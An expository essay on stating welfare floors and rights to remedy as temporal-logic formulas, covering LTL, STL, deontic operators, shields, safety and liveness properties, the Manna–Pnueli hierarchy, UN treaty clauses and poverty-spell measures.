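# Welfare floors and individual rights as temporal-logic specifications

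## Welfare floors, rights and the logics used to state them

A welfare floor is a minimum level of some measured welfare variable, such as income or food supply, that an institution guarantees to each person. The guarantee may allow a person to fall below the minimum for a limited time. Temporal logics are formal languages for statements about the order and timing of events, such as that something always holds, happens eventually, or happens within three steps. Computer scientists use them to specify how programs and machines must behave. These languages also suit welfare floors and individual rights, because both concern what happens to a person over time. Examples include "nobody goes more than two months without support" and "every harm is eventually remedied". Once a guarantee is written as a formula, a program can check a record of events against it and, under some conditions, block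 decisions that would violate it.

A welfare floor is needed because maximising total welfare can leave some people with nothing. Suppose a program distributes aid to maximise the sum of recipients' welfare. If one recipient gains little from each unit of aid, perhaps because she is ill, the program may maximise the sum by giving her nothing, and it will then do the same in every later round. The sum does not show that the same person loses out each time.

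The philosophers John Rawls and Robert Nozick both objected that utilitarianism treats separate people as if they were parts of a single life. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* reconstructs the argument, it can be rational for a person to accept a loss to spare herself a larger one, but it does not follow that one person should accept a loss to spare someone else a larger one. The entry also gives a utilitarian reply that does not require merging people. It starts from the claim that it is rational to minimise losses wherever they fall, and treats the single life as the special case with only one person. The argument for a floor therefore needs a premise that utilitarians reject, that gains can offset losses within a life but not across lives. Someone who rejects that premise may still want floors, but only as a rule of thumb for raising the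 total.

### Rights as constraints and rights as goals

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) Nozick distinguished two ways to treat rights. The first makes respect for rights a goal, so the best action is the one that leads to the fewest violations. Nozick called this a "utilitarianism of rights". LibreTexts' *Anarchy, State, and Utopia (Robert Nozick)* gives an example of what it would allow, which is punishing a person known to be innocent to calm a mob that would otherwise violate more rights. The second treats a right as a side constraint, a limit on what each agent may do regardless of what crossing it would achieve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with an agent A who can stop W from killing three people only by killing B. A should kill B if the goal is to minimise killings, but the side constraint forbids it even though W will then kill the three.

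A temporal specification is a constraint that is either true or false of a given history. A single breach makes it false, whatever benefits occur elsewhere in the history.

The form of Nozick's rights carries over to welfare floors, but their content does not. His natural rights are negative. They list things nobody may do to a person, and everybody can respect them at once by refraining. A welfare floor is positive, because somebody has to supply something, and supplies can run out. (Nozick also objected to imposing sacrifices on some people for the sake of a better distribution, so he would have objected to a floor paid for by compulsory taxes.) The difference between negative and positive rights affects how one writes the formula. A can always make "A never kills" true, because it describes A's own acts. "Nobody is ever killed" describes the world, and W can make it false whatever A does.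 A floor resembles the second formula in this respect, so an institution has to find out whether it can provide a floor before promising one.

Philosophers also disagree about how absolute a constraint should be. The chapter *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011) objects that Nozick's discussion slides from "to some extent" to "entirely". Nozick left open whether rights give way when respecting them would lead to what he called "catastrophic moral horror". A plain temporal formula makes no exception for catastrophes, so a designer who wants the floor to yield in one has to write that exception into the formula and decide in advance what counts as a catastrophe.

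### The household example

In this small, constructed example, an allocator serves *n* households and can support *c* of them each month, where *c* is less than *n*. A household without support in a given month is below the floor that month.

Suppose an allocator can support two of three households, A, B and C, each month. A month's support adds 10 units of welfare to A, 9 to B and 4 to C. An allocator that maximises total welfare supports A and B every month, for a total of 19, and never supports C, because any pair that includes C yields at most 14.

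Minimising violations does not help C either, if a violation is a month that some household spends below the floor. Exactly one household misses out each month whatever the allocator does, so a year contains twelve violations whether they all fall on C or rotate among the three. A k-step floor, which guarantees that no household stays below the floor for more than *k* consecutive months, distinguishes these two policies. With *k* = 2, always supporting A and B breaks the guarantee in the third month, while strict rotation never breaks it.

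Stating this formally requires three terms. An atomic proposition is a basic statement that is true or false at a given step, such as `belowC`, "household C is below the floor this month". A state is the condition of the system at one step, described in the logic only by which atomic propositions are true. In a month when the allocator supports A and B, `belowC` is true and `belowA` and `belowB` are false. A trace is one complete history of the system, written as a sequence of states. In the trace for strict rotation, only `belowC` is true in the first month, only `belowB` in the second and only `belowA` in the third, and the pattern repeats without end.

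Program verification, the field of computer science that proves programs correct, has long used a close relative of this example. *Temporal Reasoning without Transitive Tables* (2007) takes it from earlier work by Zohar Manna and Amir Pnueli. An allocator shares one resource among several requesters, each of which signals when it requests the resource and when it releases it. The properties to verify include that at most one requester holds the resource at a time and that no requester receives it without making a new request. These rules protect the resource and the order in which the steps occur. A welfare floor adds a limit on how long a requester may go without the resource.

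### Linear temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) adds four operators to the ordinary "and", "or", "not" (¬) and "if … then" (→). A formula is true or false at each position in a trace, and a trace satisfies the formula if the formula is true at the trace's first position.

| Operator | Example | Plain reading |
|---|---|---|
| X (next) | `X ¬belowC` | Next month C is not below the floor. |
| F (eventually) | `F ¬belowC` | This month or in some later month, C is not below the floor. |
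| G (always) | `G ¬belowC` | C is not below the floor now or in any later month. |
| U (until) | `¬cutC U heardC` | The office hears C's case at some point, and does not cut C's support before then. |

X and U suffice to define F and G (Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni, *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning*). `F p` abbreviates "true until p", and `G p` abbreviates "not eventually not p".

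The two-month floor for household C is then `G ¬(belowC ∧ X belowC ∧ XX belowC)`, which means that C is never below the floor for three consecutive months. For a general *k*, the bracket contains *k* + 1 terms. LTL has no way to express "every household", so the specification repeats the formula for A and B and joins the copies with "and". This structure matters morally because a conjunction is false if any part is false, so the good fortune of A and B cannot compensate for a violation of C's floor.

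A right to a remedy has a different form, `G(harmC → F remedyC)`, which means that whenever C suffers a harm, a remedy follows at some time. In one chapter, Nozick treats rights as claims that others may override if they compensate the victim, which lawyers call protection by a liability rule. Elsewhere he treats them as claims that others may not override without consent, even if they pay, which is protection by a property rule. `G(harmC → F remedyC)` is close to the liability rule, and `G ¬harmC` is close to the property rule if `harmC` means a harm without C's consent. For enforcement, it matters that `G ¬harmC` is a safety property, so a finite record can prove that someone has broken it. `G(harmC → F remedyC)` is a liveness property, and no finite record can prove a violation because the remedy could still come later.

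### Signal temporal logic

LTL can handle numbers only after they have been turned into true-or-false statements. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) specifies a controller for a 100-litre water tank with the conditions `G(level > 0)` and `G(level < 100)`, treating each comparison as one atomic proposition. The specification's automaton distinguishes only three bands: less than 1 litre, between 1 and 99, and more than 99. An income floor of 100 units written this way would record whether a household is below the floor, but not whether it has 99 units or 5.

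Basic statements in signal temporal logic (STL) compare a real-valued signal with a threshold, and STL's operators have explicit time bounds. Let `wC` be C's monthly income and the floor be 100. The formula `G[0,120] F[0,2] (wC ≥ 100)` means that, for every month in the next ten years, C's income is at least 100 in that month or in one of the two months after it. With monthly readings, this is the same two-month floor as before, limited to a fixed period.

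STL also assigns each trace a robustness, a number that measures by how much the signal satisfies or violates the formula. Suppose C's income over six months is 120, 90, 80, 105, 95 and 110. The runs of three consecutive months have highs of 120, 105, 105 and 110. The robustness of the same guarantee is the smallest of these highs minus 100, which is 5.

If C's income in the third month had been 10 instead of 80, the robustness would still be 5, because the formula concerns how soon C recovers, not how far C falls. A guarantee against deep falls requires a separate clause, such as `G[0,120] (wC ≥ 50)`.

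### Deontic operators

Deontic logic concerns what ought to happen, whereas LTL and STL describe what happens. Its main operators are "obligatory", "permitted" and "forbidden". In the traditional scheme, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) lays out, one of them is enough to define the rest. If `O(p)` means that *p* is obligatory, then *p* is forbidden when `O(¬p)` holds, and permitted when `¬O(¬p)` holds. (Many authors write F for "forbidden", which is easily confused with LTL's F for "eventually".) A conditional duty takes the form `O(supportC | destituteC)`, which means that supporting C is obligatory when C is destitute.

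Obligation resembles necessity in its logic, except that whatever is necessary must be true, whereas `O(p)` can hold while *p* is false because people violate obligations. In the usual semantics, *p* is obligatory if it holds in every world that is acceptable by the standards of the actual one, and the actual world need not be one of them. `G(destituteC → supportC)` is what Neufeld and colleagues call a compliance specification, a temporal formula that is true of exactly the traces on which nobody violates the norm. It therefore differs in meaning from the duty to support C, which remains in force even on a trace where the office neglects C and the formula is false.

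The best-known system, standard deontic logic, deals awkwardly with scarcity. Separate obligations to support A, B and C this month together imply an obligation to support all three. If we add an axiom that the office can support only two, this becomes an obligation to do the impossible, and a theorem of the system says that no such obligation exists. The three duties then contradict one another, although each looks reasonable on its own. Logicians have contested the principles behind this result. In LTL, the formula requiring monthly support for all three is false on every trace the office can bring about, but no duties contradict one another because the logic contains none.

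### Shields

A shield is a program between a decision maker and the world that replaces or blocks decisions that would break a specification. Alshiekh and colleagues describe shields that act before the decision, by giving the decision maker a list of safe actions to choose from, and shields that act after it, by replacing the chosen action if it is unsafe. Both kinds must look ahead. In the water-tank example, the valve must stay open for at least three seconds once it opens, and up to 2 litres flow in each second, so the shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, well before any overflow. To look ahead, the shield needs a model of the world. The model can have few states and no probabilities, but it must allow for everything the real environment might do. If the world does something that the model excludes, the proof of safety no longer applies.

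For the three households, a shield applied before the decision would rule out any pair whose selection would make a later breach of the floor unavoidable, and the allocator would choose the best remaining pair by its own criterion. The shield's model would include how many households the office can support and how long each has gone without support. The shield would also need accurate data on who is below the floor, because it enforces the formula on the labels it receives and would not protect a household that the office wrongly records as supported.

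Designers want a shield to interfere as little as possible. *Follow the STARs* (2025) describes shields as intervening only when the system would otherwise surely violate its specification. The construction by Alshiekh and colleagues is more cautious than this, since it removes any action after which the modelled environment could force a violation, even if it might not do so. In a welfare office, it would sometimes override an allocation that would have turned out well.

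### The available evidence

Evidence on whether this approach works comes from several kinds of research. Logicians prove what a given language can and cannot express, and other proofs establish when some strategy can enforce a formula against every behaviour the model permits. Researchers in machine ethics and law translate existing norms into formulas and report where the translation fails. Simulations show what shielded programs do in small artificial worlds. Studies of people and institutions bear on whether readers agree about what a rule requires and whether offices meet their deadlines. These studies concern the world directly but usually don't involve formulas, while the proofs are certain only for their models.

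Very little of this work appears to apply temporal logic explicitly to welfare floors. Most of the relevant results come from verification, machine ethics and algorithmic fairness. They apply to welfare floors only to the extent that a household resembles a process waiting for a resource, or an applicant assessed by a classifier.

The closest match is probably *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic with Mean-Payoff Guarantees* (2026), which extends a temporal logic of strategies with formulas that can require each player's long-run average payoff to reach a threshold. Applied to the worst-off player, this requirement is an egalitarian guarantee. The logic can impose fixed thresholds but cannot compare the payoffs of two strategy profiles, so it can express "everyone averages at least 100" but not "nobody does worse than under the old policy". A long-run average also protects less than a k-step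 floor, because good years can offset a year without support. *Designing Equilibria in Concurrent Games with Social Welfare and Temporal Logic Constraints* (2023) combined LTL specifications with both the sum and the minimum of players' payoffs.

Research on algorithmic fairness has produced shields, but they protect groups rather than individuals. A classifier can treat two groups equally and still refuse the same individual every time. The shields in *Fairness Shields* (2024) monitor a classifier's decisions and keep the measured bias between groups under a limit. In tests on well-known datasets, they did so in every run over a fixed horizon, and in most runs when the requirement recurred every period. Fairness shields are also newer than shields for LTL. *Energy Shields for Fairness* (2026) lists only one earlier work that enforces fairness while a system runs.

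*Online Social Welfare Function-based Resource Allocation* (2026) studies almost the same problem as the household example, but without temporal logic. An algorithm repeatedly distributes *k* resources (*k* is not a number of months here) among a fixed population of *n* and learns as it goes. The paper proves that its total loss of welfare over *T* rounds, compared with the best policy, grows roughly like *n* + √(*nkT*), so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. However, welfare here depends on each person's expected utility before the draw, and equal expectations do not guarantee a floor. If the three households drew lots every month for the two places, each would have the same chance, but each would also have a 1/27 probability of missing any given three months in a row. Over ten years, household C would have about a 96 per cent chance of going without support for three consecutive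 months at least once.

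## Which guarantees are safety properties and which are liveness properties

A finite record can prove a violation of a safety property, such as a ban on harm, but not of a liveness property, such as the right to an eventual remedy.

Lamport's *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (1977) introduced both terms for concurrent programs. Informally, a safety property states that something will not happen, and a liveness property states that something must happen. In his first example, a producer puts messages into a buffer that can hold *b* of them, and a consumer takes them out. He proved the safety property that the number of messages always stays between 0 and *b*. The proof covers even executions in which only the producer ever takes a step. A liveness proof has to exclude such executions, because a consumer that never gets a turn never receives a message. Similarly, a welfare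 office that has stopped work still obeys the rule "pay nobody twice" but breaks the rule "pay everyone who qualifies". Lamport later described safety as what a program is allowed to do and liveness as what it must eventually do, and noted that rigorous definitions came only after the paper.

### Bad prefixes and extendable prefixes

*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) formally defines safety and liveness. It treats a property as the set of infinite traces that satisfy it. If a program stops, its final state is repeated forever to make the trace infinite. A prefix is the finite part of a trace up to some step.

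A property P is a safety property if every trace that violates P has a bad prefix, which is a prefix that no continuation can turn into a trace in P. P is a liveness property if every finite history has at least one continuation that puts the whole trace in P. Let σ be an infinite trace, σᵢ its first *i* states, α a finite history and β an infinite continuation. Then:

```
Safety:    for every σ not in P there is an i such that,
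           for every β, σᵢβ is not in P
Liveness:  for every α there is a β such that αβ is in P
```

A bad prefix identifies the step at which a safety violation became final, whereas a liveness violation has no such step. The "good thing" that liveness requires need not be a single event. Alpern and Schneider's example is freedom from starvation, which requires a process to make progress infinitely often.

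Boker, Henzinger and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and Liveness of Quantitative Properties and Automata*, explain the definitions with an imaginary "ghost monitor" that watches a trace one step at a time and tracks which outcomes remain possible. It can detect any violation of a safety property after finitely many steps, but it can never detect a violation of a liveness property. "No second request before an answer to the first" is therefore a safety property, and "every request eventually receives an answer" is a liveness property.

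The definition of liveness requires only that a good continuation exists among the sequences of states under consideration, even if nobody can bring it about. "All three households eventually stay above the floor for good" is a liveness property if we allow any sequence of states, even though an office with two places a month can never achieve it.

### Every property has a safety part and a liveness part

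The only property that is both a safety property and a liveness property is the trivial one that every trace satisfies. Many properties are neither, but Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Their proof is topological. It treats traces as points in a space, where a safety property is a closed set of points and a liveness property is a dense one.

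For any property P, let S be the set of traces that have no bad prefix for P. S is a safety property because every trace outside it has a bad prefix, and it is the smallest safety property that contains P. Let L be the set of traces that are in P or outside S. Any trace in both S and L must be in P, so P is the intersection of S and L.

It remains to show that L is a liveness property, meaning that every finite history has a continuation in L. If a history has a continuation in P, that continuation is also in L. If it has none, the history is a bad prefix, so all its continuations are outside S and therefore in L.

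Because L contains every trace that has already failed beyond repair, the liveness part has little value without its safety part. Combining liveness properties is also risky, because their intersection may not be a liveness property. Suppose a flat has room for one family, and consider the promises "family A eventually lives there for good" and "family B eventually lives there for good". Each is a liveness property, since any finite history could continue in a way that fulfils it, but no trace satisfies both. Alpern and Schneider used the same construction to prove that, whenever a system has more than one state, every property is the intersection of two liveness properties. The intersection of two safety properties is always a safety property, though it can be empty if the two rules contradict each other.

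### The floor with and without a time limit

The absolute floor, `G ¬below`, is a safety property. Its shortest bad prefixes end in the first month below the floor, because no later month can undo the violation.

The k-step floor is also a safety property. The two-month version in the household example was `G ¬(below ∧ X below ∧ XX below)`. An equivalent formula is

```
G(below → F≤k ¬below)
```

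where `F≤k p` means that *p* holds now or within the next *k* steps. LTL can express it by nesting: `F≤2 p` abbreviates `p ∨ X(p ∨ X p)`. A bad prefix is any history that contains *k* + 1 consecutive months below the floor.

A small automaton can check this formula by counting. It has *k* + 1 safe states, numbered 0 to *k*, and one failure state. The number records how many months in a row the household has just spent below the floor. For *k* = 2 the transitions are:

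| Current state | If the household is below this month | If it is not below this month |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | go to 1 | stay in 0 |
| 1 | go to 2 | go to 0 |
| 2 | go to failure | go to 0 |
| failure | stay in failure | stay in failure |

Checking many households takes only one counter for each. A program that plans for all the households together has to consider every combination of counter values, and *n* households have (*k* + 1)ⁿ safe combinations. With three households and *k* = 2, there are 27, but only seven ever occur if exactly one household misses out each month. With ten households and a twelve-month limit (*k* = 12), there are about 138 billion.

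### Eventual remedy and lasting adequacy

The right to a remedy, `G(harm → F remedy)`, is a liveness property if a remedy always remains possible. Any finite history, however many harms it contains, can then continue with a month that brings a remedy, followed by months free of harm. Alpern and Schneider call every property of this form a liveness property if the promised event can happen.

That condition matters for rights because some harms have no remedy. For such a harm, `F remedy` is false at every step, so the formula reduces to `G ¬harm`, which is a safety property. For example, nobody can compensate the dead in person, so a promise to do so is logically equivalent to a promise that nobody will die. More often, a remedy is possible only while the victim is alive. If we consider only traces in which nobody receives a remedy after death, a history in which the victim dies without one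 is a bad prefix. The right is then neither a safety property nor a liveness property. Its safety part is "nobody dies with a harm unremedied".

A single remedy after ten harms also makes the formula true, because that remedy satisfies `F remedy` in each of the ten months. To require a separate remedy for each harm, a drafter has to give each harm and its remedy their own propositions, such as `harm1` and `remedy1`, or add a counter.

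Lasting adequacy, `F G ¬below`, means that from some month onwards the household never falls below the floor. It is a liveness property because any history, however many bad years it contains, could be followed by permanent adequacy. A long run of good months does not confirm it, because the household could fall below the floor next month and the lasting period would have to start again.

### The Manna–Pnueli hierarchy

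Eventual remedy and lasting adequacy are both liveness properties, although one concerns events that may keep recurring and the other concerns a condition that must become permanent. Manna and Pnueli (1990), in *A Hierarchy of Temporal Properties*, introduced a finer classification that separates them. It starts with a test that every finite history either passes or fails, and asks which prefixes of a trace must pass:

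- In a **safety** property, all prefixes must pass.
- In a **guarantee** property, at least one prefix must pass. (This technical sense of "guarantee" is much narrower than the ordinary one.)
- In a **recurrence** property, infinitely many prefixes must pass.
- In a **persistence** property, all but finitely many prefixes must pass.

*Infinite Trace Objectives with Finite Trace Techniques* (2026) describes the classes using the quantifiers ∀, ∃, ∀∃ and ∃∀ over prefixes. Recurrence is ∀∃, which means that for every prefix there is a longer one that passes.

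Eventual remedy is a recurrence property. A prefix of a history passes the test if every harm in it has been remedied. If infinitely many prefixes pass, every harm is eventually remedied, because the next passing prefix after a harm must contain its remedy. Lasting adequacy is a persistence property. A prefix passes its test if the household is not below the floor in the latest month.

Recurrence and persistence each include all safety and guarantee properties. *Symbolic Synthesis for LTLf+ Obligations* (2026) describes the class of Boolean combinations of safety and guarantee properties, which is called obligation but is unrelated to deontic obligation. Combinations of recurrence and persistence properties form the largest class, reactivity. *Efficient Normalization of Linear Temporal Logic* (2023) restates the theorem that every LTL formula belongs to this class, so the hierarchy covers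 any right that LTL can express.

| Guarantee | Formula | Most precise class | Can a finite record prove a breach? | Can it prove fulfilment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never below the floor | `G ¬below` | safety | yes | no |
| Never below for more than *k* months | `G(below → F≤k ¬below)` | safety | yes | no |
| A hearing takes place | `F hearing` | guarantee | no | yes |
| A remedy follows every harm | `G(harm → F remedy)` | recurrence | no | no |
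| Permanently above the floor from some month on | `F G ¬below` | persistence | no | no |

Engineers seem to write mostly safety properties. The documentation of Spot, a program that analyses temporal formulas, applies this classification to a well-known collection of 55 specification patterns. Its page *Exploring the temporal hierarchy of Manna & Pnueli* lists 37 of the patterns as safety properties, 12 as recurrence properties and one as a persistence property. These patterns come from software and hardware, so the count doesn't show what people want from a welfare office.

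### Due process

The right "no eviction until a hearing, and a hearing takes place", written in LTL as `¬evict U hearing`, is neither a safety property nor a liveness property. An eviction before any hearing is a bad prefix, so the formula is not a liveness property. A trace with no eviction and no hearing violates the formula but has no bad prefix, so the formula is not a safety property either.

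To separate the parts we need a weaker operator, W, which Manna and Pnueli call "unless". `¬evict W hearing` means that no eviction comes before a hearing, and it allows the hearing never to happen as long as the eviction never happens either. Then

```
¬evict U hearing  =  (¬evict W hearing) ∧ F hearing
```

where the first part is a safety property and `F hearing` is a liveness property.

An office that never schedules hearings and never evicts anyone satisfies the safety part. A tenant might be content with that, since she keeps her home, but a prisoner awaiting trial would not be content with `¬convict W trial`, which permits unlimited detention without a conviction or a trial. Manna and Pnueli describe the same problem in program design. If a specification forbids two processes from using a resource at once but doesn't require that each eventually gets access, a system that never grants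 access satisfies it. Similarly, an office that serves nobody satisfies a rule that it must serve its waiting list in order.

The split into a safety part and a liveness part is not unique. The construction in the proof above yields a different liveness part from `F hearing`, namely "either the right is respected or an eviction has already come first". Both versions produce the same formula when joined to the safety part. After an unlawful eviction, however, `F hearing` still requires a hearing, while the other version does not.

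The formula also requires only one hearing ever, so a hearing in 2020 would permit an eviction in 2030. The formula `G(notice → (¬evict U hearing))` fixes this by starting a new requirement with each eviction notice, but it needs a companion rule against evicting without notice.

Spot can produce a monitor, an automaton that reads a finite record and reports when that record has become a bad prefix. If a formula is not a safety property, its monitor accepts some traces that do not satisfy the formula. A monitor for the due-process right would detect an eviction before a hearing but would never report a failure to hold the hearing.

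### What a deadline changes

Adding a deadline to the right to a remedy gives `G(harm → F≤k remedy)`, a bounded response property. This is a safety property. Its bad prefixes contain a month with a harm and the *k* months after it, with no remedy in any of those *k* + 1 months. The k-step floor has the same form, with `below` as the trigger and `¬below` as the response.

Henzinger (1992), in *Sooner Is Safer Than Later*, attributes this shift to the progress of time. "Something good will happen soon" behaves like a safety property because the clock will reach the deadline. He therefore defines safety and liveness relative to a condition such as the progress of time. In the household example, each step is a month, so time advances by definition. If each step were instead a case that the office closes, the office could avoid reaching step *k* by closing no more cases, so a deadline that protects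 people has to be set in calendar time.

With a deadline, a claimant can show on a particular date that the office has broken its promise, without evidence about what it may do later. But a short deadline *k* may be impossible to meet. If the office could support only one of the three households each month, no schedule could keep a one-month floor, because two months would provide only two places for three households. A longer deadline is easier to meet but permits more suffering before anyone can complain. The formula also treats a remedy on the first day the same as one on the last.

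A missed deadline also makes the bounded formula permanently false, so a remedy one month late counts the same as no remedy at all. Since most people would still want the late remedy, a designer should keep `G(harm → F remedy)` as a requirement and check it separately. Joining the two formulas with "and" would add nothing, because any trace that meets the deadline also satisfies the unbounded formula.

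### A bound that exists but has no stated value

Sometimes nobody can state the bound *k* in advance. Kupferman, Piterman and Vardi, in *From Liveness to Promptness* (2007), point out that the bound may depend on a system that does not exist yet, and that a large bound makes the automaton large. Designers therefore often write `F` when they mean "within some reasonable time". The paper shows that this can be misleading and proposes PROMPT-LTL, which extends LTL with an operator `Fp`, "promptly eventually". A system satisfies a formula with `Fp` if there is a single number *k* such that every trace satisfies the formula with `F≤k` in place of `Fp`.

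Their counterexample translates to a welfare setting. Suppose a household falls below the floor for at most one month, which can come at any time. Every trace satisfies `F G ¬below`, because each household eventually stays above the floor permanently. But for any *k*, some trace has its bad month after month *k*, so no single bound covers every trace, and the office can't name a date by which all households will be permanently above the floor.

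To decide whether a common bound exists, Kupferman and colleagues divide each trace into alternating green and red blocks and replace every prompt promise with the requirement that the event occur before the end of the next block, or immediately after it. If no block is longer than *k* steps, no wait exceeds 2*k*. They then show that the blocks can have bounded lengths, using the fact that the systems or strategies have finitely many states. They prove that checking a system against a PROMPT-LTL formula, or deciding whether some strategy can satisfy one, is in the same complexity class as the corresponding problem for LTL.

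A prompt promise is less useful than a deadline to a person waiting for a remedy. The promise describes the whole set of traces that the office could produce, and she has only one incomplete trace. However long she has waited, the unstated bound could be longer. The promise is more useful to someone who inspects the office's procedures, because a procedure that allows unlimited delay violates it even if nobody has waited long so far.

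Kupferman and colleagues also show how easily a conditional promise can leave its time limit unclear. The promise "if the claimant eventually files her papers, the office eventually pays" could mean that payment has no time limit, a fixed limit, or a limit that depends on how quickly she files. The formula `F file → F pay` expresses only the version with no limit, and it is true even if the payment comes before the papers.

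### "Eventually" when the record ends

All these definitions assume infinite traces, but programmes close and people die. Over a fixed horizon of, say, 120 months, "eventually" means "by month 120". Every property is then trivially a safety property, because any violation can be detected by then.

On a finite trace, `F G ¬below` and `G F ¬below` are both true exactly when the household is not below the floor in the final month. Over infinite time, `G F ¬below` requires only that the household be not below the floor infinitely often. A programme that left a household below the floor for 119 months and lifted it out in the last would satisfy both formulas on a 120-month trace. The right to a remedy becomes stricter near the end of the trace, because a harm in month 120 needs its remedy in the same month.

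Even the two versions of the two-month floor can give different results when the record ends with a household's first month below the floor. `G ¬(below ∧ X below ∧ XX below)` is true, because the record contains no run of three months below the floor. `G(below → F≤2 ¬below)` is false under the usual finite-trace rule that "next" is false when no next step exists. Repeating the final state forever, as Alpern and Schneider do for programs that stop, makes both versions false, because it turns one month below the floor into an endless run of them. A designer has to decide how to treat cases still open at the end of the record, and one sensible choice is to count them as undecided.

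*LTLf+ and PPLTL+* (2024) separates the finite and infinite parts of a specification. A designer writes a test for finite histories, then uses the quantifiers of the Manna–Pnueli hierarchy to state which prefixes must pass it. These logics can express exactly what LTL can. They make it harder to confuse passing the test at the end with passing it every month, but they don't specify what an institution should do when its funding ends.

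### Human-rights law

Two United Nations treaties of 1966 contain clauses that resemble these formulas. The formulas below are interpretations of those clauses, and a lawyer could reasonably prefer others.

Article 2(1) of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights obliges each state to take steps "to the maximum of its available resources", with a view to "achieving progressively the full realization" of rights such as food, housing and health care. The duty to take steps can be approximated by `G(¬realised → F step)`, which is a liveness property. Reading the article as a promise about the final outcome gives `F G realised`, a persistence property. This is also a liveness property, and no report from any year could prove a breach of it. That reading is probably too strong, since the article does not promise that every state will fully realise these rights.

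Progressive realisation sets no deadline, but the committee that monitors the treaty insisted in its General Comment No. 3 (1990) that this must not deprive the obligation of meaningful content. It said states must begin to act within a reasonably short time after the treaty enters into force for them. "Reasonably short" is a bound with no stated value, but unlike the bound in PROMPT-LTL, it can acquire one later, when the committee judges a particular state's delay.

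Under the same comment, "deliberately retrogressive measures" require the most careful consideration and full justification. If we measure the enjoyment of a right on a scale of levels, a strict ban on decline would be `G(atleast3 → X atleast3)`, with a similar formula for each other level. This is a safety property because a single fall gives a bad prefix. The committee's rule is milder. It concerns deliberate measures, so a fall caused by drought need not breach it, and it allows justification. The formula `G(retrogressive → justified)` is closer to the text and is also a safety property, provided somebody can decide at the time whether a measure is justified.

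A strict ban on decline and a duty to progress would together guarantee lasting full realisation if the scale has finitely many levels. A state that never drops a level, and always eventually rises from any level below the top, must reach the top and stay there. If each rise has a deadline, we can also calculate the longest this can take. On a scale of five levels with at least one rise every three years, a state that starts at the bottom reaches the top within twelve years. The argument fails on a continuous scale, where a state could make ever smaller improvements forever without reaching the top.

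General Comment No. 3 also sets out a minimum core, a duty to ensure "minimum essential levels" of each right. This duty is better written as `G(manydeprived → justified)` than as the individual floor `G ¬below`. The committee's example is a state in which "any significant number of individuals" lacks essentials such as food or basic shelter, so a single person below the minimum may not be enough for a breach. Such a state is also only presumed to be in breach, and it can answer by showing that it has made every effort to use the resources at its disposal. In General Comment No. 14 (2000), on health, the committee was stricter and stated that no circumstances justify a failure to meet the core obligations listed there, which removes the exception and leaves `G ¬manydeprived`. All these versions are safety properties. The texts support a welfare floor for each person less clearly than their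 language of individual rights might suggest.

Article 2(3) of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights is the closest legal counterpart to `G(harm → F remedy)`. It obliges states to ensure that anyone whose rights they violate has "an effective remedy", that a competent authority determines the claim, and that the authorities enforce any remedy granted. The last two duties add `G(claim → F decision)` and `G(granted → F enforced)`. None of these clauses sets a deadline, so a literal translation gives liveness properties. The word "effective" arguably excludes a remedy that arrives too late to help, but it does not specify how late is too late.

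The Human Rights Committee, which monitors this treaty, has addressed some harms that no later remedy could repair. Its General Comment No. 31 (2004) states that the right to an effective remedy may in certain circumstances require interim measures to avoid continuing violations. Such measures keep the victim's history from becoming a bad prefix while her case is pending.

Other clauses of the same treaty set time limits without numbers. Article 9(3) requires the authorities to bring a person detained on a criminal charge "promptly" before a judge. In General Comment No. 35 (2014), the committee said that 48 hours is ordinarily sufficient and that any longer delay must be absolutely exceptional and justified by the circumstances. A detainee can check whether 48 hours have passed, but someone still has to judge whether the exception applies.

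## Guarantees about durations, totals and averages

A k-step floor limits how long one spell below the floor may last, but not how many spells a household goes through or how much total time it spends below the floor. "Nobody stays below for long" could refer to any of these quantities.

Suppose household D repeatedly spends two months below the floor and one month above it. Household E spends the first four months of the year below the floor and the other eight above it. An x marks a month below:

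```
Month   1  2  3  4  5  6  7  8  9 10 11 12
D       x  x  .  x  x  .  x  x  .  x  x  .
E       x  x  x  x  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
```

D spends eight months below the floor and E only four, but D's year satisfies the two-month floor and E's violates it in the third month. In general, a *k*-step floor lets an office leave a household below for *k* out of every *k* + 1 months, or two thirds of the time for *k* = 2 and six sevenths for *k* = 6.

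If we count the months below the floor within a moving window, which household is worse off depends on the window's length. In its worst three-month window, D has two months below the floor and E has three. In the worst window of five or six months, both have four. With windows of seven months or more, D does worse.

### Poverty spells and poverty counts

Economists who measure poverty over time disagree in the same way. *A Class of Chronic Poverty Measures* (Foster 2007) uses two cutoffs to identify the chronically poor: a poverty line and a minimum share of time spent below it. With the second cutoff at 50 per cent, D is chronically poor and E is not. The order of the months does not affect this measure.

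Bossert, Chakravarty and d'Ambrosio (2010), in *Poverty and Time*, argue that the order should matter because the harms of poverty accumulate. They consider two consecutive periods in poverty much harder to bear than two separate ones. Their index weights each period by the length of the spell it belongs to:

```
P = (1/T) · (L₁p₁ + L₂p₂ + … + L_T p_T)
```

Here *T* is the number of periods, pₜ is the depth of poverty in period *t* (zero if the person is not poor), and Lₜ is the length of the unbroken spell that contains period *t*. If pₜ is 1 for every month below the floor, each spell contributes the square of its length. D has four spells of two months, which gives 4 × 2² = 16, and E has one spell of four months, which gives 4² = 16. Both households therefore score 16/12, although only E's year violates the two-month floor and only D is chronically poor by Foster's measure. A fifth consecutive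 month below the floor would raise E's score to 25/12.

Bossert and colleagues derive the index from three requirements. For a single period, the index must equal the poverty of that period. If someone is poor throughout a record and it is split in two, the scores of the parts must add up to the score of the whole. If the split falls next to a period out of poverty, the score of the whole must instead be the average of the parts' scores, weighted by their lengths. Cutting a record wherever poverty starts or ends shows why only one formula satisfies all three. A spell of length *L* scores the sum of its poverty values, and averaging multiplies that sum by *L*/*T*, where *T* is the length of the record, so each period in the spell gets the weight *L*/*T*. Bossert and colleagues do not claim that this is the only plausible index.

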